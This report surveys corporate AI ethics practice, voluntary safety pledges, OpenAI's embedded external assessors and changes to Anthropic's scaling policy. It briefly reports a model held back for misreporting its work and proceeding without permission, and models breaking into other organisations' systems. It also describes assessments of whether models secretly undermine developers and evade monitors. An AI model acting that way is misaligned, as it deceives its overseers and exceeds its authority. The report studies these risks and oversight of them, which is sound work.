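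Product teams often consulted ethics staff after training a model, shortly before its planned release. By then, collecting better data would have delayed the launch. One practitioner in *Minimum Viable Ethics* had therefore learned to focus on fixes that a team could still make at that stage. Ethics staff who joined during design had better experiences, because the team could still change direction.

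**Ethics staff had no authority to require fixes.** They could usually measure a problem, but product managers decided whether to do anything about it. At a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, an applied scientist who joined a major launch three months before release was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." At another company, the ethics team got a fairness measure built into the system that engineers used to test product changes, but a team member said that getting people to act on it was a separate problem. Some practitioners thought product managers were the right people to weigh ethics against cost and usefulness.

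Companies judged product teams by numbers such as revenue and monthly users, which rewarded launches. An intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged had to look for proof that slowing the platform down would lose less money than not slowing it down, but he never saw any. Fairness was also hard to turn into a target. When ethics staff recommended tools for measuring it, engineers asked whether they needed to score 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer.

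**Frequent reorganisation** could undo the work of ethics staff without formal power, even if nobody had decided against it, because they relied on knowing the right people in product teams. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company. An ethics team can hardly influence managers who don't know it exists, though six replies are weak evidence of how common this is.

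These conditions left individuals carrying the risk. One interviewee, who had started the AI ethics work at his company, quit because he expected to be the one to find a serious fault just before a launch and had no protection if he spoke up. Ali and colleagues found that such pressure often fell hardest on people from marginalised backgrounds.

Ethics staff may exaggerate how often companies ignore them, since they remember the arguments they lost and may never hear of an engineer who fixed a problem unprompted. But what people outside the ethics teams said was not much more reassuring. A director at one large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the business for racial bias in its algorithms.

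### What did change products

The most effective argument for a change was that the law required it. One practitioner told Ahlawat and colleagues that a single lawyer saying so would override any amount of disagreement from executives. Because of existing or expected legislation, some companies had entire teams documenting models or reducing unfairness in ad delivery.

Compulsory reviews also helped. At some companies, a product team had to pass an ethics review before release, alongside its privacy and security reviews, and make any essential changes. Teams knew the review was coming, so they had a reason to think about possible harms earlier. At least one such process began as voluntary, with ethics staff asking teams one by one to take part, and became compulsory once the company's leaders backed it. Only a small minority of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described anything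 similar.

When no law or review required a fix, ethics staff often argued that it would improve the product. An interviewee whom Ali and colleagues call Kate rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and instead offered to help them make something better. This approach works well for faults that annoy customers, such as a chatbot that makes things up.

A crisis could also give ethics staff unusual power for a while. During elections or public unrest, or after bad press, companies let them change models quickly. One engineer built a way to distinguish types of sensitive content during such periods, and the work grew into a broader project.

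Each approach left some problems unaddressed. A manager who worked on fairness said there was virtually no way to start a project that hurt the product and addressed no legal risk in the near or medium term. At some companies, ethics teams did so much legal compliance work that they gave little attention to explainability and users' control over the product. Arguments based on product quality did little to help small groups of users. An engineer who wanted to promote better local civic content met resistance because such content was too small a part of the platform to affect the product team's main targets.

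Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the software industry's term for the most basic product a company can release. Staff seldom won arguments by citing the published principles. The principles may still have mattered indirectly, because companies had hired many of these staff to put the principles into practice, and the staff then found other ways to persuade their colleagues.

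Sometimes ethics and product teams compromised. Before the launch of one generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team refused to limit a feature it was excited to sell, but accepted more cautious settings in parts of the system it cared less about.

### What practitioners and start-ups report

People who build AI give a more favourable account in surveys. *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. Two-thirds were recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and the rest through online forums and social networks. Of the 307 with experience of AI development, about 68% said they considered ethical principles "always" or "often" in their work.

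More specific questions produced less impressive answers. Only about half of the managers said their company regularly audited its AI systems for compliance with ethics principles. About 56% of the analysts who write system requirements said they always or often included ethics in them. The survey reached only three AI ethicists with development experience. They said they evaluated systems at project milestones or after an incident, and none chose continuous evaluation or a check before deployment.

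Baldwin and colleagues also found that people who knew more about AI laws and government initiatives said they considered ethics more often, while years of experience made little difference. Learning about the rules might encourage people to think about ethics, but people who already care about ethics are also more likely to read the rules.

A survey of AI start-ups asked about costly decisions as well. Bessen, Impink and colleagues, in *Ethics and AI Startups*, report that 58% of the start-ups had ethical AI principles. The researchers asked these companies what they had done because of them:

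| Action | Share of start-ups with principles |
|---|---|
| Made more diverse hires | 69% |
| Considered diversity when selecting training data | 46% |
| Dismissed an employee | 30% |
| Dropped training data | 28% |
| Turned down business | 9% |

Turning down business was the clearest sacrifice on the list and the rarest. Only about 5% of all respondents (a total that includes start-ups without principles) had done it, though some of the others may never have faced the choice. Even so, a charter is supposed to make a company drop useful data or refuse a customer when its principles require it, and the cases where this happened are some of the best signs that written principles can constrain a small company.

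It is less certain that the principles caused these decisions. Start-ups that shared data with large technology companies or had experience of European privacy law were more likely to adopt principles and act on them. Bessen and colleagues suggest that the large companies may be setting norms by advising partners to follow their policies. A start-up may therefore have dropped a dataset to protect a partnership or avoid a fine, and might have done so without any principles of its own.

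Self-reports probably overstate the effect of written principles. Most people know that "often" is a better answer than "rarely" when someone asks whether they consider ethics. People can also consider a principle and still decide against it every time. And an employer who dismisses someone for misusing data may credit the company's principles when any sensible employer would have done the same.

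One AI researcher in the survey by Baldwin and colleagues admitted to lying in the ethics statements of research papers and repeating the same two sentences about the work posing no risk. Anyone who measured good practice by counting ethics statements would have included those papers.

### What makes a business code work

Other companies had codes of ethics long before AI companies had principles, and there is more research on those codes. *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents* (Kaptein, 2009) summarises Kaptein and Schwartz's (2008) review of 79 studies. Of these, 35% found that codes were effective, 16% found a weak relationship, 33% found no significant relationship, and 14% had mixed results. One study found that a code could be counterproductive.

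Kaptein suspected that the results varied so much because researchers usually asked only whether a company had a code, and surveyed 2,390 people at larger US organisations to find out what else mattered. Respondents reported what misconduct they had seen or knew of first-hand in the past year, such as misleading customers or offering improper gifts. Asking about other people's behaviour reduces the temptation to make oneself look good, a clear advantage over asking developers how ethical they are.

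Having a code explained only about 2% of the variation in how much misconduct people reported. Publicising it more often added about 3 percentage points. Communication quality, meaning whether employees found the information available, clear and useful, added another 11 points. Managers' conduct added 13 points even after Kaptein accounted for the other factors, and immediate managers mattered more than senior ones.

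The questions about managers covered whether they set reasonable goals, were approachable with bad news, and would refuse to authorise unethical conduct to meet a business target. Ethics staff found similar things missing in technology companies, where a product manager with a fixed launch date has good reason not to want bad news.

The survey can't prove that better managers cause less misconduct. The same people rated their managers and reported the misconduct, so an employee who disliked a manager might have rated the manager poorly and also reported more misconduct. But experiments that Kaptein cites also suggest that management affects conduct. In one with business students, codes had an effect only when they came with sanctions. In another, people with specific goals were more likely to behave unethically than people asked to do their best, especially when the goals brought financial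 rewards. There is also some evidence that training helps. In a survey of 302 senior financial executives, training on a code was associated with more ethical decisions.

This helps explain the ACM experiment. McNamara and colleagues gave people a code without the training, sanctions or committed managers that seem to make a code work.

### How far the findings apply to frontier labs

The two interview studies don't name the companies involved, and some of the larger ones may well build frontier models. A few interviewees had worked on generative AI, and some of them said their companies knew before release about faults that later dominated the news but did not prioritize fixing them. The survey by Baldwin and colleagues is further from the frontier, since many of its respondents built products with cloud services or models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

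Staff at frontier labs almost certainly face the same pressure to launch and, as OpenAI's dissolved safety teams suggest, the same frequent reorganisations. A safety researcher who depends on personal contacts in a product team would be as vulnerable to a reorganisation as the ethics staff at a social media company.

The labs' formal safety frameworks are different, though, and the interviews in *Minimum Viable Ethics* ended in July 2023, before any lab had published one. A framework that requires certain tests before release works much like the compulsory reviews that helped ethics staff. California law also now requires large labs to follow their own frameworks, so safety staff there can make the argument that practitioners found most effective. But most frameworks take effect only after training, when ethics staff at product companies found it hardest to win changes.

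How well safety staff do may also depend on the type of risk. OpenAI said it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not always honest about its work and carried on without asking permission. Customers would have noticed both faults, so product managers had their own reasons to want them fixed. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is a harder case, because almost no customer would notice the problem and the safeguards might block legitimate scientific work. An argument from product quality would be weak there, so a lab would need a rule that its staff can enforce even when the product team disagrees.

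Ahlawat and colleagues suggest that a company can test whether such a rule works by counting how often a team releases a change even though the model exceeds a limit on a measure of bias. A frontier lab could keep and publish the same record for the capability thresholds in its safety framework.

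## Do companies keep the safety promises they make to governments?

AI companies have kept some of these promises and missed others, and in many cases outsiders can't tell which. Since 2023 the leading labs have made three main sets of pledges to governments, all of them voluntary:

| | White House commitments (2023) | Seoul commitments (2024) | White House accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 15 companies, then Apple in 2024 | 16 companies at first | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
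| Main duties | Test models, share information on risks, protect model weights, report publicly | Publish a safety framework; hold back a model if its risks can't be reduced enough | Set up internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Verification | None | Companies' own public reports | An outside auditor, though the accord doesn't say who chooses it |
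| Penalty | None | None | None |

A company that misled customers about keeping a pledge could still face a consumer protection suit, and laws such as SB 53 now address some of the same issues as the pledges.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. Under the eight commitments, the companies would red-team their models, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would also label AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

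The commitments covered only new models more powerful than existing ones and were to last until regulation on the same issues took effect. The White House created no mechanism to monitor them.

OpenAI reported on its own progress a few months later. One promise, which was easy to keep and to check, was to establish or join a forum for developing safety standards. OpenAI said it had done so by co-founding the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

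Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the fullest outside assessment in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each using words from the original text, and scored all 16 companies on each. A company got one point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 gave enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers scored every case independently and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest.

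The average score was 53%:

| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 73–83% | OpenAI (83%), Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%) |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 43–53% | IBM (53%), Nvidia and Salesforce (50%), Cohere (43%) |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. Companies that signed in July 2023 scored higher on average than those that signed in September, though both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business practices were closer to the commitments. If so, part of their high score reflects things they would have done anyway.

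The companies scored best on labelling AI-generated content, at 92%. That score is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models got the points automatically, but the eight that made such models still averaged about 84%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which helps to sell them anyway.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but only 17% fits the companies' individual scores.) Eleven companies scored zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft shared the top score of two points out of three. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws averaged 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government, by giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Only Google and Inflection got the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, which OpenAI missed despite having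 the highest overall score.

A zero can mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without saying so. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish what they were doing. Silence is easiest to understand when it concerns the protection of model weights, since a detailed description of a lab's defences could help a thief. Some of the companies also hardly develop models, so they may have had few weights to protect.

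The method can be too generous as well. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the company also did something that worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The scores are therefore good evidence of how well companies document their promises and weaker evidence of whether they keep them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges require companies to report what they did for each commitment, partly to clarify whether the pledge changed anything.

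### Seoul and the missing safety reports

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more demanding. The 16 companies that signed included Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. They agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, to explain how they would stay below it, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't. They also promised to be open about how they did this, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit.

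The companies' frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By about then, ten of the original 16 had published something, counting an unfinished draft from xAI. Samsung and the French lab Mistral were among those that had not. xAI said it would complete its draft within three months, missed that deadline too, and published a finished version in August.

Several labs also released models before publishing safety reports on them. Google gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published a short report about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promise, and Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety report the following month. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety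 report, saying that the model was not at the frontier.

It is hard to call any of these cases a clear breach, because the Seoul text doesn't say how soon a report must follow a release. But a safety report is most useful before people use the model, and a company that can call a widely available model "experimental" can delay the report for as long as it likes. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 is more reasonable, since less capable models usually pose less danger, but it also left OpenAI to decide which of its models needed a report.

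No company is known to have abandoned a model because of the Seoul promise. This could mean that no model has reached an intolerable level of risk, but the companies set those levels themselves and can revise them.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes a regular report card on the labs, the AI Safety Index. For the 2025 editions, its staff gathered evidence on more than 30 indicators in areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Outside experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute combined the grades.

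The companies could also answer a questionnaire, where they could report work they had not publicised. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK government safety institutes and three private groups as outside testers of its o3 model, and said the testers had received both early versions and the final release candidates. The questionnaire reduces the gaps in public disclosure that affected the White House study, but the companies are still reporting on themselves, and the panel has to decide how far to trust their answers.

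No company got more than a C+ in the July 2026 edition of a study of AI companies' safety, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The top grade a year earlier was also a C+. The evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier safety commitments. Google DeepMind had responded to the previous edition, in December 2025, by saying in general terms that its safety work would keep pace with its models.

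The finding about weakened commitments is more informative than the grades because anyone can check it by comparing two versions of a company's policy. A letter grade depends on how the panel weighs quite different things, and the institute's own views may influence what it measures. The finding also exposes a gap in the Seoul pledge, since a company that publishes a framework and later relaxes it has still kept its promise to publish one.

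### The White House accord of September 2026

Six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence after several of them disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The accord's four layers of control are partly a response to those incidents.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company's own controls should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats in particular, and should keep models from entering technical systems in unintended ways. The board committee receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and has to make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

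The accord doesn't set standards for these audits, but the companies agreed to meet regularly and develop shared ones, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Until they do, an auditor can report that a lab's controls work "as intended" even if the lab designed them to do little.

President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", which leaves damage to the companies' reputations as the main penalty for breaking it. The threat of regulation could be another, but Trump weakened it on the day of the signing by promising never to stifle the technology. Rugaber and colleagues reported that he also suggested about ten people would join a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise" and said he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between labs would reduce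 the risks.

OpenAI has since cited the accord for two steps it took. In late November it published measurements of perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text, and proposed that labs use perplexity to compare their models when setting safety standards. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledging that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. OpenAI therefore gave up some secrecy by publishing the figures, although the accord didn't require it to publish them. OpenAI also invited outside assessors to work inside the company.

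### Assessors inside OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, more than two weeks before the accord, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI. He was following a similar pledge by Anthropic. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
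| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is not yet settled |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of how models behave | Six weeks, with a longer assessment planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings to be public |

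According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the programme supports its commitment under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. That is plausible, because the accord specifies little about how much an outside evaluator must see. Altman's promise was more demanding. These assessors mostly can't read internal messages or ask a colleague what went wrong, as an employee usually can.

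Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) cites Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can use OpenAI's internal Slack. Apollo's staff must tell OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees it hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

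Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff can examine several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' reasoning. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access.

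#### What the assessors can publish

Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the full version of the report will go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

Apollo has similar limits. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can also say when OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential to the agreement.

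These terms are better than the ones OpenAI offered a year earlier. Contract extracts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) show that outside testers needed the company's written approval before publishing anything, so a tester could hardly have told readers that OpenAI had withheld something important.

#### Who checks for conflicts of interest

OpenAI's rules include sections on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. OpenAI must approve the Transluce employees who take part and can screen them for conflicts, so it helps judge whether its own assessors are independent. Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. In 2025 OpenAI said it offered to pay all its outside assessors, regardless of their findings, and that some declined.

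Evaluators can also have conflicts of interest that don't involve money. Apollo and OpenAI have done research together, which gives Apollo useful knowledge but also a relationship to protect. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* says The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing a deal of that size is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire's work still looks more like consulting than an audit.

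Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The article also describes an earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which had much worse judgment than human researchers. Apollo has four months, which should allow a more careful investigation if it sees the right evidence.

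Apollo and OpenAI already disagree about the access OpenAI is giving for Apollo's safety assessment. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access the company planned to give at the start. Chen said assessors had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, along with transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused.

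Both descriptions could be accurate. Apollo might have excellent access to one training run and still be unable to answer its own questions, such as whether models have tried to undermine safeguards during internal use. Researchers at Nightingale expect Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

Mowshowitz makes the more basic objection that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo could find that a model behaves well without learning whether OpenAI ran every test it had promised. Still, OpenAI has changed its conduct by letting outsiders see material it would previously have kept private. The accord probably deserves only part of the credit, because Altman had already made a stronger promise after the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's pledge.

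### What happened in the chemical industry

Chemical companies had made similar promises a generation earlier. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later the main American trade association for chemical manufacturers introduced a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow principles and six codes of practice, on subjects such as preventing pollution, handling chemicals safely and informing neighbours. In the early years members reported their own progress, no outsider had to verify it, and the association expelled nobody for failing to comply.

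Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American law already required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so King and Lenox didn't have to rely on what members said about themselves. They followed more than 3,000 factories owned by members and non-members from 1987 to 1996 and compared each factory's releases with the amount expected for its size and industry, giving more weight to more dangerous chemicals.

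Members improved no faster than non-members and, if anything, more slowly. Companies in dirtier parts of the industry were also more likely to belong, probably because they had the most to gain from a better reputation.

King and Lenox concluded that opportunism had outweighed any pressure members felt to copy each other's good practices, or any shame at falling behind. Because the association had no effective way to punish members, a company could benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the expensive work to others. King and Lenox thought self-regulation was hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

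Later research is more mixed. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran found in 2013 that the programme had substantially reduced accidents at members' plants, but their separate study of pollution found that it had made members' emissions worse. One possible reason is that an explosion damages a company's own factory, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. A similar difference might apply to AI, because a lab has its own reasons to stop agents from crashing its servers but fewer to spend money preventing harm that would fall mostly on strangers.

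The White House accord calls for an outside auditor, which Responsible Care lacked at first, but it has no procedure for expelling a company that ignores the audit. Researchers would also struggle to repeat King and Lenox's test on AI labs. Nearly all the leading American labs have signed the same pledges, which leaves few non-signatories for comparison, and no law requires labs to report a common measure of risk the way factories must report toxic releases.

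## Why do labs withdraw promises that have become costly?

A lab can make a promise in good faith and later have good reasons to drop it. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the best plan to announce today is not the best plan to follow when the time comes. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that wants to keep people off a flood plain. The government does best to announce that it will never build flood defences there. But once people have built houses, it does best to protect them, and if people expect this, they will build despite the announcement.

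A promise to pause AI development can fail in the same way. When a lab makes the promise, the danger is years away, but the promise immediately attracts cautious staff and reassures lawmakers. The sacrifice comes later, when a model gets close to the dangerous level. By then the lab has already had most of the benefit, and its main reason to keep the promise is the trust it would lose by breaking it. That isn't always enough. In 2025, for instance, Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons.

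### Two labs and a pause

Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose two labs have both promised to pause if their models become dangerous, and the models now have. In this invented example, the first number in each cell is Lab A's payoff and the second is Lab B's:

| | Lab B pauses | Lab B continues |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Lab A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. Continuing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both continue and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused.

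Continuing is always worth exactly 1 more than pausing, so any penalty above 1 for continuing makes pausing the better choice. With a penalty of 2, a lab that continues gets 2 instead of 4 if the other lab pauses, and −1 instead of 1 if the other continues.

A promise to pause only if the other lab does can also work, without any penalty, if each lab can check on the other. Suppose A makes this promise. B should then pause, because A will match whatever B does, and B gets 3 if both pause but only 1 if both continue.

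A might still be tempted to cheat once B has paused. Suppose the payoffs are monthly, and B takes a month to notice and then resumes work for good. A gets 4 in the first month and 1 in each later month, instead of 3 every month, so after two months it has 5 rather than 6. A gains from cheating only if the chance of the race continuing for another month is always less than one in three. A lab might believe this if it thought one more month would give it a lead nobody could close. Both labs also need to trust the arrangement enough to pause in the first place, because a lab that expects the other to keep working still does best by doing the same.

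The example leaves out a good deal. There are more than two labs, and an agreement between the leaders would not constrain a third that never joined. Labs may disagree about whether a model is dangerous at all. They can also choose something between pausing and continuing, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations. The table includes no payoff for the people a catastrophe would hurt. And a lab that cared enough about safety might value racing ahead alone at less than 4.

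Some competitors may have different payoffs. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, has argued that the current race doesn't fit this kind of model, because some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity. If such a company would rather race than have everyone stop, its payoff for a joint pause is below 1, and a conditional promise gives it no reason to pause.

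### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case of a lab withdrawing a promise that had become burdensome. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place in time. GovAI quotes Anthropic's description of the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

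The exit clause about competitors was at first very narrow. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0, from October 2024, broadened the clause to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. An ordinary race against a less careful company could meet this condition. Anthropic said that if it lowered its safeguards, it would make a case to the US government for regulation.

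Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy too. Under version 2.0, a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help no longer automatically triggered stricter safeguards, but prompted more testing instead. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave reasons for each change, and some were persuasive. It argued, for example, that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, and that an employee stealing the model would hardly affect this danger.

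By early 2026, another obligation was close to taking effect. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, a threshold called AI R&D-4, the company would have to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained neither the threshold nor the obligation.

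The timing fits time inconsistency but doesn't prove it. Karnofsky had been pushing for a rewrite since February 2025. Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although it believed the policy didn't yet require one.

### What replaced the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The company says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

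The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it plans to do itself is widest for AI that can dramatically speed up research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even its own staff, including the chief executive, couldn't use the model to cause a catastrophe. The developer would probably also need security good enough to stop most state-backed thieves. Anthropic's own plans for this threshold, none of which requires it to stop, are ambitious research projects on security, detailed logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and reports on the results.

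It did keep its existing ASL-3 protections, which include filters meant to block help with biological weapons. It also added three measures to make its conduct easier to judge.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals with target dates. The company calls them "not hard commitments", but says it will try to avoid lowering a goal just because it can't meet it. One goal was to build an internal method that found ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The result was specific and useful, but Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it.

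Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks. It has to explain why it believes the benefits justify those risks. If its reasoning depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on changes to the policy and a review by Claude of part of the risk assessment.

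Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a model above the research threshold and the public version leaves out information they would need to judge the risk. Karnofsky defended not requiring review earlier, arguing that few suitable reviewers exist and that an unfair one could do great damage because Anthropic could not easily rebut a review based on secret information. GovAI replied that Anthropic could have done more to help create suitable organisations, for example by committing to work with them.

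#### The appendix on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
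| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a clearly better safeguard at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

This leaves out the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic also doesn't have to delay if it lacks evidence about its competitors, and labs know little about each other's unreleased models. Karnofsky acknowledged this difficulty and thought these commitments had fairly small benefits and downsides.

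In the two-lab example, Anthropic used to promise that it would pause, and now promises that it will pause if the other lab does. The new promise is easier to keep, but it only works if the labs can check on each other, and the appendix doesn't include a way for them to do that.

#### Later versions

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company is free to pause voluntarily and "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even outside the listed situations. This suggests what Anthropic intends, but it could consider a pause, reject it and still comply.

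Anthropic also rewrote the research threshold. The original threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. This second test isn't met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow progress by as much. Anthropic said it wanted to identify the start of a process in which AI improves itself faster and faster, and that this had proved hard to define.

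One of the July changes reduced scrutiny inside Anthropic. The company had promised to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who had ordinary security clearance. It now has to share the complete reports with at least 200 employees, while the others get a version with a few redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information.

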